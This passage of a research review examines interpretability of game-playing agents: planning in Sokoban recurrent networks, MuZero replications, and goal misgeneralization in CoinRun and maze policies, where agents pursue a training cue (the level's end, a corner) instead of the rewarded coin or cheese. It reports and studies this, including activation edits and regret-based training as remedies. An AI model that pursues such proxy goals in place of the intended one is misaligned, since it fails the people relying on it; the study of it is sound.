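DeepMind used 1,016 TPUs for each board game. For each Atari game it used 40 TPUs for 12 hours, or 480 TPU-hours, while He and colleagues needed about 80 GPU-hours for a Breakout agent. Guei and colleagues used networks with two or three blocks, compared with MuZero's 16. They trained on about 31 million samples per game, while DeepMind used 2 billion for a board game.

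The difference in strength from the original MuZero varies greatly between games. Guei and colleagues' agents scored 19.65 in Pong and 359 in Breakout, against the original's 21 and 864. In Ms. Pacman, their agent scored 4,529, below the 6,952 of DeepMind's human testers, while the original scored 243,401. The teams evaluated their agents differently, but that can hardly explain a more than 50-fold difference in Ms. Pacman scores. A poor model of the game's ghosts in the small agent is therefore weak evidence about the original.

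The sizes of the errors and the depth at which predictions break down probably depend on this distance. The failure of unguided search in Breakout probably does too, since a larger network with more varied training data might predict rare actions much better. By contrast, both DeepMind and Guei and colleagues found that long searches help in Go but eventually stop helping in some Atari games. Since this pattern appears at both scales, small network size is unlikely to be the cause.

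The mismatch between observed and predicted hidden states is harder to judge. The original MuZero's loss also doesn't penalise using two codes for one position, and its larger hidden states leave more room to do so. But training on far more positions might push it toward a single code that works everywhere. Anyone with the original weights could test this by running recorded games through $h$ and $g$ and comparing the hidden states.

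## Plans inside retrained Sokoban agents

MuZero plans by running a search program over its learned model. DeepMind also tested whether an agent could learn to plan without a search program or a separate model. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained such an agent on several puzzles, including Sokoban, and concluded from its behaviour that it had learned something like planning. Outside researchers later retrained the agent, looked for plans in its activations, and changed those plans to see whether the agent would follow the new ones.

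### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward, and the player can't pull it back. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box that reaches its target too early can block the corridor another box needs. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to work out most of the solution before pushing any boxes.

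DeepMind's levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose outer squares are walls. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Guez and colleagues generated 900,000 training levels and tested the agent on separate levels. They also built "medium" and "hard" sets from levels that earlier agents had failed ten times.

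The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM works like the LSTM in OpenAI Five, except that its memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them with convolutions, which let neighbouring squares affect each other. Each of the 32 positions in that list is a channel, so one channel forms a map of the whole board. The version that worked best across the puzzles, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each action. If $f$ is one run (a tick), $i_t$ is the encoded board and $s_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous step, then

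$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

The network computes its policy and value from the encoded board and the last layer's output after the third tick. The repeated ticks give it time to improve an answer, and its memory lets it continue at the next step, though nothing in the design makes it try out moves.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the ordinary test levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and I2A, an agent built to simulate the future with a learned model, solved 84%.

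Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning. First, the agent coped well with unfamiliar levels. After training with four boxes, its solve rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Second, it learned from relatively few examples. When trained on 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had practised, while a version with one layer and one tick did 33.5% worse. Third, it benefited from extra time. When the researchers forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium levels, whereas an ordinary LSTM agent did not improve.

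A planner should behave in these ways, but so might a network that doesn't plan. Extra time will also help such a network if its response to a complicated board takes several ticks to settle. Guez and colleagues called their approach "behaviourist" and deliberately avoided defining planning by an agent's inner workings.

### Retraining the agent

DeepMind released the levels, videos of trained agents and a playable demo. Guez and colleagues mention no trained weights in their paper, so anyone who wanted to examine the network from the published materials had to train a new one.

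FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, trained five DRC(3,3) networks for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), and released the models, code and probes. Each network started from different random weights and trained for 2.003 billion steps of play. The paper reports the amount of training in game steps, not in hours of computing or money. The network it studied solved 99.2% of the ordinary test levels after a billion steps, about the same as DeepMind's 99%. FAR.AI's memoryless network solved 95.4%, compared with 96% for DeepMind's.

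An earlier replication by another team had learned more slowly and levelled off lower. To compare progress during training, Taufeeque and colleagues extracted DeepMind's learning curves from the PDF of the paper. The curves agreed for DRC(3,3) but not for the version with one layer and one tick, which was less stable when FAR.AI trained it. Guez and colleagues list 2,042,376 weights for DRC(3,3), while FAR.AI's has 1,285,125. When Taufeeque and colleagues asked, the original team confirmed that the two networks were of comparable size and that some of the published figures were typographical errors.

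Guez and colleagues report a penalty of 0.01 points per step, but FAR.AI used 0.1, and this difference remains unexplained. Unless DeepMind's figure is another misprint, the retrained agent had ten times as strong an incentive to finish quickly.

Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* on a University of Cambridge computing service. They trained it for 250 million steps, an eighth of FAR.AI's total. FAR.AI's network solved 95.4% of ordinary levels after 100 million steps and 97.9% after 500 million, so the shorter training probably produced a somewhat weaker player. The three teams also gave their agents different inputs. DeepMind's agent received an 80×80 image of the board, FAR.AI's received one coloured pixel per square, and Bush and colleagues' received an 8×8 grid with seven numbers per square.

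### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan on the squares the plan involves. For each square, they asked whether the agent would push a box off it later in the game and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. They also asked whether the agent would step onto the square and, if so, from which direction it would next arrive. The answers depend on the rest of the game, so they recorded 3,000 games and used what happened later as labels.

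The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers on one square. They did far better than probes given the raw board at the same square, and adding the eight surrounding squares barely helped. The agent therefore keeps information about its future moves on the squares where it will make them. The OpenAI Five studies lacked a raw-board control, but the control is easy to beat here because a single raw square contains no information about the rest of the level. Probes would also beat it on a network that only collected information about nearby walls and boxes on each square.

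The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes change as the agent computes. In one example, the agent begins with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions grew steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks of computation.

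To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues changed them. If $\mathbf{g}_{x,y}$ is the list of 32 numbers on a square and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the probe's vector for direction $k$, the intervention is

$$\mathbf{g}'_{x,y} = \mathbf{g}_{x,y} + \mathbf{w}_k.$$

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected the levels to expand each set to 200. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" along that route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

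| Layer changed | Agent takes long way | Same, random vectors | Box takes long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence of a plan representation, because changing the activations changes what the agent does. However, the random vectors also worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between vectors. In some of these levels, it may be easy to push the agent off the short route. The researchers also repeated the "never" part of the change at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would stick to a new plan after a single edit.

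Bush and colleagues also examined checkpoints from the first 50 million training steps. Checkpoints with more readable plans gained more from extra time to compute. This fits the idea that the agent uses the time to improve its plan, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions.

### Plans 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on FAR.AI's network but tested them on the hard levels, where greedy play fails. The probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, while the median solution in the ordinary training set takes only 30 steps. The 90% figure ignores false alarms, but the probe's F1 score, which includes them, was also high at 86.4%.

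Long-range predictions don't require memory. The researchers' memoryless network had a similar F1 score (84.5%), and its probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy. The network computed its plan from scratch at every step, and the plan did not improve as the game went on.

For their interventions, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations $\mathbf{h}$ only as much as needed to raise the probe's score for a direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

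$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{p}).$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's vector for that direction. If the score is 5 and $\alpha$ is 30, the formula adds enough of $\mathbf{p}$ to raise the score to 30. If the score is already above 30, the formula adds nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

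In 24,000 cases from hard levels, the box moved as the edit directed 49.3% of the time. Many failures came from edits that would have pushed a box somewhere useless, which the agent tended not to follow. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

Editing the agent's own walking direction worked only 7.1% of the time, though Bush and colleagues had succeeded in over 90% of their levels. Much of the difference probably comes from the levels. Theirs gave the agent two workable paths to the boxes, whereas on a typical hard level the box routes largely determine where the agent must walk.

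### Pacing to gain time

FAR.AI's agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, which lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of them beginning in the first five steps, and suspected that the agent was gaining time to compute.

Several results suggest that the agent moves in cycles to gain time to plan. Its plans were worse at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68%), and they improved about 60% faster per step during cycles. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

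They also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time it spent doing either stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training rewards the delay itself. Each step loses 0.1 points, so a six-step cycle loses 0.6. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a cycle roughly makes up for its penalty if it raises the chance of finishing by six percentage points.

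Taufeeque and colleagues call the pacing "purposeful", which may go too far. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, so the network may not clearly represent that the agent is pacing. The agent may pace only because its plan is unsettled, and training would not have removed this behavior because it helped.

The extra time helps the agent avoid greedy mistakes. Standing still for six steps raised its solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the roughly 5% gain that Guez and colleagues reported. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it otherwise put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, it cut off a box while pushing another toward its target. When it stood still first, it moved the boxes in a different order and left enough room.

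### Path channels, one square at a time

Probes show that a plan is present but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the same FAR.AI network to find out. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and found that many can be read without a probe. A high value in a "box down" channel at a given square means the agent plans to push a box down from that square. The researchers call these path channels and count 59: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine directions.

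In one example, a single box has two equally good routes to its target, down then right or right then down. Suppose the target is two squares down and two squares right of the box. The network chooses a route as follows.

1. The weights that read the board put positive values in the "down" and "right" channels on the box's square. They do the same on the squares from which a push would reach the target.

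2. Convolutions called plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments. If $D_{r,c}$ and $R_{r,c}$ are the "down" and "right" values in row $r$ and column $c$, a simplified version is

$$D_{r+1,c} \leftarrow D_{r+1,c} + w\,D_{r,c}, \qquad R_{r+1,c} \leftarrow R_{r+1,c} + u\,D_{r,c}.$$

A box pushed down from row $r$ arrives in row $r+1$, where it can continue down or turn right. The weight $w$ is larger than $u$, so routes tend to go straight. Other kernels extend the route backward from the target, and the two ends meet in the middle.

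3. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a route from running through a wall or past the target.

4. Both routes now claim the box's square, one through the "down" channel and one through the "right" channel. Each channel strengthens itself and weakens its rivals. With illustrative weights of 0.5 and −0.2, starting values of 1.0 for down and 0.9 for right become 0.32 and 0.25, then about 0.11 and 0.06. Down's lead has grown from 11% to about 80%, and in the real network other inputs keep the winner active. In the researchers' example, down wins by the end of the second step because its weight for strengthening itself is slightly larger.

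5. The agent's channels copy the box's route, shifted one square up, because the agent must stand above a box to push it down. Four more channels pick out the move at the agent's current square, and another four spread it across the board, where the output layers read it.

After the agent pushes a box, the new board state clears that part of the route from the network's plan. If a second box must later cross the same square in a different direction, the network stores that move in separate long-term channels until the first box has gone.

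The negative values also let the network abandon a bad route. In a larger level, a route growing backward from the target runs into a wall. The wall's negative value spreads back along the route to the last junction and weakens the preferred direction there, so the alternative can grow.

### How well the account stands up

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps of the game, which cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Since there are more path channels, they also tried erasing a random 37 of them, which still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

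Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the agent's channels, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The paper argues that probes pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's moves support this well, but the improvement for boxes is too small to be much evidence.

The researchers also ran more specific tests on the individual steps. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" weaken each other, both routes stayed active. When they made the wall's negative values positive, the network tried to route a box through the wall. They repeated the second test on 512 levels, where the change stopped the network from abandoning a route in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones.

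The account also explains a failure on larger levels that could not be diagnosed from behaviour alone. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output layers, which accept only 10×10 boards, with a small probe so that it could play larger levels. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were bigger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 within the original size. On zigzag levels it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16, however long it had to compute. In the path channels, its routes fade as they get longer. When the weights that extend the routes were multiplied by 1.2, the same network solved zigzags up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan went into a loop on one 40×40 level.

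The four other FAR.AI networks developed similar channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. The researchers labelled those channels with an automatic method that partly agreed with their manual labels (F1 score 73.7%), so the channel counts for each network are approximate. Bush and colleagues' separately trained agent also seemed to build routes from both ends. The two projects are not fully independent, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI worked on both and FAR.AI adapted some of its probes from Bush and colleagues.

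### Does the agent search?

Bush and colleagues thought the agent's method strongly resembled a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted, with low confidence, that the agent searched, because they found no activations that assigned each plan a value. The path channels mostly resolve this disagreement. The network holds rival routes at once, and removing the connections between them prevents it from choosing one. This demonstrates comparison more directly than anything yet shown for Leela.

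However, the network compares the strength of activations, which isn't the same as expected reward. The researchers started it with two partial routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. It normally chooses short routes only because they connect sooner.

Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues an objective through internal reasoning, and treat the path activations as something like its estimate of value. The evidence that the agent plans is strong, but the claim that it has an objective is weaker, because a mechanism can find a workable route to a target without any general measure of how good an outcome is.

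Their explanation is also incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The researchers don't know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can change which plan it picks, for no apparent reason. In one simple level, it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

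## Learned goals in small maze and platform-game policies

Sokoban reveals little about what an agent pursues, because putting boxes on targets is the only worthwhile goal in the game. To separate two goals that go together in training, like gold and victory in Dota 2, researchers need a game they can alter. Procgen, OpenAI's open set of 16 games, is easy to alter. A program generates every level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few. Researchers can edit that program so that certain cues always appear together in training, then separate them later.

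The agents in these experiments are testbeds and do not reproduce any closed system. Findings about them are useful even if they do not transfer to larger systems, but they are not direct evidence about OpenAI Five or AlphaStar.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In the Procgen game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end during training and moved it to random places afterwards. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

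In a 2019 forum post, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had suggested a maze version of this experiment, in which a mouse learns to find cheese that is always in the top-right corner. Langosco and colleagues built it, along with two other games.

| Game | In training | In testing | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end |
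| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow diagonal line | Red line and yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, so the spare keys were worthless. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys displayed in its on-screen inventory.

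Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often in testing, and raising that percentage helped further. Even agents trained without any moved coins missed the coin slightly less often than the researchers calculated for an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin had some influence on them. Varying the position of the cheese had less effect on the mouse. Networks trained with the cheese anywhere in a square region at the corner kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

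"Run to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall at the end. To find out which the agent had learned, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the network's value output was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy and the value output therefore favoured different things, neither of them the coin, which makes it awkward to describe the network as having a single goal. They can differ because the value output helps to train the policy but doesn't choose the moves.

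### OpenAI's released CoinRun networks

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had already looked inside a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They trained the network for about two billion steps, until it failed only around 1 level in 200. They used attribution to divide its value output into contributions from individual activations, then grouped these contributions with the same factorization that DeepMind used for its maps of AlphaZero. Many of the resulting features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

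To check one of these features, the researchers made the agent partly blind to buzzsaws. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the feature's direction in the activations, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2},$$

which removes everything along $\mathbf{v}$ before the layer can use it. Buzzsaws then ended 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. With truly invisible buzzsaws the original network failed 32.20% of levels this way. The edit therefore achieved about 39% of the effect of complete blindness, and the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

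The edit is good evidence that the feature helps the agent dodge. Attribution is less reliable as evidence of what the agent pursues. Hilton and colleagues noted that a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, so the coin's usually positive contribution to the value output may not mean that the network had learned to value coins. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and make much the same predictions in training.

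Moving the coin breaks this tie, and outsiders could run this test because OpenAI released the network's weights. On the levels made for the moved-coin experiment, the released network also ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because OpenAI's network had trained on an earlier version of CoinRun that shows the agent's speed in a corner of the screen. The new levels therefore differed from its training levels in more than the coin's position.

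OpenAI also released the edited networks, networks for all 16 Procgen games, and a series trained on different numbers of CoinRun levels. Networks trained on 100 levels completed under 65% of new ones, and two researchers who rated the networks' features could interpret few of them. Networks trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new ones, and the researchers could interpret between 70% and 96% of the features. Hilton and colleagues suspect that varied training produces interpretable features, though they call the idea "highly unproven" and their ratings subjective. Varied levels do not by themselves prevent goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues also used 100,000 levels, but never varied the coin's position.

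### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goals of one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Alexander Turner proposed and supervised the project. The network has 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze.

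When the cheese is not in the corner, this network sometimes steers the mouse to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares. Many mazes have a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. In 5,239 runs in mazes of this kind, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so the network had clearly learned more than "go to the corner".

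The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner in a straight line, or farther from the decision square, either in steps or in a straight line. A logistic regression on these three distances predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", so it made 38% fewer errors. The distance to the corner contributed the most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

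It would be surprising for the straight-line distance to the cheese to matter, because the mouse can't walk through walls and an efficient route depends only on the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that the network is attracted to cheese that is close by in the image. But including this distance improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and they are less confident in its influence than in the step count's.

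The maze that Procgen generates from random seed 0 shows how the researchers then worked on the network itself.

1. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and the network receives an image of the maze. About halfway through, it has computed 128 channels, each a 16×16 map, for a total of 32,768 activations. In 11 of these channels, which the researchers picked out by eye, high values mark where the cheese is.

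2. The researchers run the network on the same maze without the cheese and subtract these activations from the first set. The difference is the "cheese vector".

3. They subtract this vector from the activations as the mouse moves. At each square the mouse now behaves as it would if the cheese were hidden.

4. They try the same vector in the maze from seed 795, which has different walls but has its cheese in the same place. The mouse ignores the cheese there too. In mazes where the cheese is more than about two squares from that place, the vector doesn't work.

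The researchers also created a signal where there was no cheese by setting one activation in channel 55, one of the 11, to 5.5. They had tuned this value on the seed 0 maze. In many mazes, the mouse then ignored the real cheese and walked toward the location corresponding to that activation. Each activation covers a patch about 1.6 squares wide on the game's 25×25 grid.

To measure how well such edits worked, Mini and colleagues took the path from the start to the target square and averaged the probabilities the policy gave to its $t$ moves:

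$$P_{\text{path}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t}.$$

In 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave the mouse an average probability of 0.647 of making each correct move, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. At 0.647 per move, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a wrong or wasted move only about 1.3% of the time. The edits raised the chance of reaching squares at every distance from the route to the corner, but they worked less well farther from that route. Real cheese steered the mouse better than any edit, so the network has other ways of locating cheese.

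The team also tested whether the 11 channels carry only the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels must carry some other information as well. The contrast was weaker over all the squares of 30 mazes, where the move probabilities changed by an average of 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and 0.88% with it in the same place. Most squares probably dilute the average because they are in corridors, where only one direction makes sense.

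### Does a steerable signal amount to a goal?

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". On this view, the cheese channels represent the agent's target and the later layers work out how to get there. The edits to channel 55 support this view well, since changing a single activation makes the mouse take a long series of turns through a maze it has never seen to reach an empty location.

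The channels could instead encode only an object's location. Later layers might apply simple rules to that location, such as "at a fork, turn toward nearby cheese, or toward the top right if there is none". Editing the channels would then change where the network detects cheese, and the mouse would go somewhere new for the same reason it follows real cheese.

Much of the evidence fits this second reading better. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the vector works only for cheese near one location. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. If the vector encoded how strongly the mouse pursues cheese, adding it should have had some effect, unless that pursuit was already at its maximum.

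The researchers also made a "top-right vector" by comparing each maze with a version in which a path leads further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner. The researchers suggest it raises the priority of going there, but it may equally make the network detect an open path that doesn't exist.

The effect of step count is the best evidence against pure habit. In two mazes with the same straight-line distances, the mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese in the one with the longer walk. A network that only reacted to nearby cheese couldn't make this distinction, so the mouse's network must have some information about the route.

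A few experiments could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could test the network in mazes where a dead end points straight at the cheese and the real route begins by leading away from it. A network that works out how to reach a target should take the detour, even when researchers create the target by editing an activation, while the habit would lead the mouse into the dead end. They could also look for activations that change how much weight the network gives the cheese relative to the corner, without changing where it locates the cheese. Altering these activations should shift the mouse's choices wherever the cheese is. Researchers could also probe for the squares on the intended route, as they did for the Sokoban agents' plans.

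Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that needs only behaviour. It asks whether an agent's path $\tau$ is more probable if the agent seeks some goal or if it follows a fixed rule:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ runs over possible goals, $d$ runs over possible rules (called devices), and $\eta$ gives the weight of each. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if its reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The researchers tested this on paths across a 20×20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, the negative log probability was 14.1 under the goals and 30 under the rules, so the paths were about 8 million times more probable under the goals. For an agent that wandered at random until it met a memorised path, the figures were 72 and 69,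 which slightly favours the rules.

The researchers generated these paths with simple procedures they wrote themselves, not with trained networks. The rules were also very limited, since each could react only to the type of square directly ahead. A rule that also used the direction of the cheese could account for many more paths. The test can therefore show that an agent can competently reach something, but it can't exclude the kind of habit that might explain the maze network's behavior.

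### Preferences between unfamiliar objects

If an agent has something like a goal, its choices between objects should at least be consistent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with 108 agents in 8×8 mazes. Twelve agents learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one object and then a second. Brown and Young then placed two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first across 100 runs. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had encountered before.

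For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score similar to a chess Elo rating. The larger the gap between two objects' scores, the more often the agent should choose the higher-scoring one. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object an agent chose more often in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, although nothing in training required this. But an agent that headed for whatever looked most like the training object would also rank objects consistently, so coherence alone doesn't establish that an agent has a goal.

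Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first. For example, if both objects were crosses, the agent came to value crosses more and learned less about the second object's colour. An agent's preferences can therefore depend on something that stopped earning reward long ago, and an outsider who has only the final weights might not know to look for it.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line. The two studies used different objects and images, and they don't provide a general rule for predicting which cue an agent will follow.

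### Training on the levels where the agent fails

If the wrong goal survives because training seldom penalises it, one remedy is to find the levels where pursuing it lowers the score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss these levels. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can stop while the mouse still always goes to the corner.

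Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level $\theta$ and the score of the policy $\pi$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A second program, the adversary, chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the loss may be close to 1 instead of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this kind of training also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

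The proof assumes an ideal adversary, so the researchers also tested practical versions in three grid games they built, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. With ordinary training, the cheese-in-the-corner agent kept the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the cheese from the corner. The keys-and-chests game also needed about 10%, while a game with cheese on a dish needed only 1%, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

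The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer levels that separated the goals. All of them worked in the corner game when 1% of training levels did so. The best method, which edits difficult levels to make similar ones, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. When no training level separated the goals, it worked only if its edits could create levels that did.

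This best method also received each level's highest possible score from a program that solved the level exactly. Most real tasks have no such program, so the adversary has to estimate the highest possible score from the best score any run has achieved. In keys and chests, high scores on the important levels were so rare that these estimates misled the adversary, and the level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

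## Whether findings on reproductions hold for the closed originals

The maze agents were testbeds, but researchers often use Leela Chess Zero as a substitute for AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which looks for planning concepts in Leela's network, calls Leela "the open-source version of Alpha Zero". Whether a result on Leela also holds for AlphaZero depends on the kind of result.

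### The argument for transfer

Leela and AlphaZero play the same game at a similar strength and learned it by much the same method, so their networks are probably similar inside. This could mean that they contain the same information, prefer the same moves, hold the information in the same layers, or compute it with the same circuit (a set of weights and activations that carries out one computation). The similarities in game, strength and training method support some of these claims much better than others.

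The fact that a reproduction plays the same game as the closed original is mainly evidence about what information the original represents. Any strong chess network has to take account of a queen that can be captured, however it learned to play. Go provides good evidence for this. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained probes to predict which Go terms human commentators would use about a position, and the probes worked on two policy networks, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. In a comment on the blog post *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), a programmer, apparently KataGo's creator David Wu, describes a small network that developed activations that track territory, although it was trained only to predict human moves, not the winner or the score.

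Findings about how a reproduction learns are more likely to hold for the original if both use the same training method. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied AlphaZero's method in Hex and found that the tree search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. That order makes sense for any network whose policy learns to imitate a search, so it probably holds in chess too.

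But the same method can produce a much weaker player. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess version of AlphaZero trained at DeepMind by a team that included Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert, who had worked on the original. Without search, the network couldn't beat Stockfish at its lowest level. With search, it beat level 5 but no higher level. The team trained it on at most 550,000 batches of 2,048 positions, about a quarter as many positions as in the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, and changed the schedule for lowering the learning rate.

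Similar strength supports claims about which moves a player chooses in ordinary positions. However, strength usually refers to the whole engine, and a good search can make up for a weak network, as it did for Braun's. Two engines with equal ratings can also have different weaknesses.

None of the three premises mentions architecture, which largely determines where in a network information can appear. And even two networks with identical architectures need not share a circuit in any literal sense. Let $M$ be a matrix that shuffles the 256 channels of AlphaZero's network. If every layer uses

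$$\mathbf{z}'_d = M\mathbf{z}_d, \qquad f'_d(\mathbf{z}') = M f_d(M^{\top}\mathbf{z}'),$$

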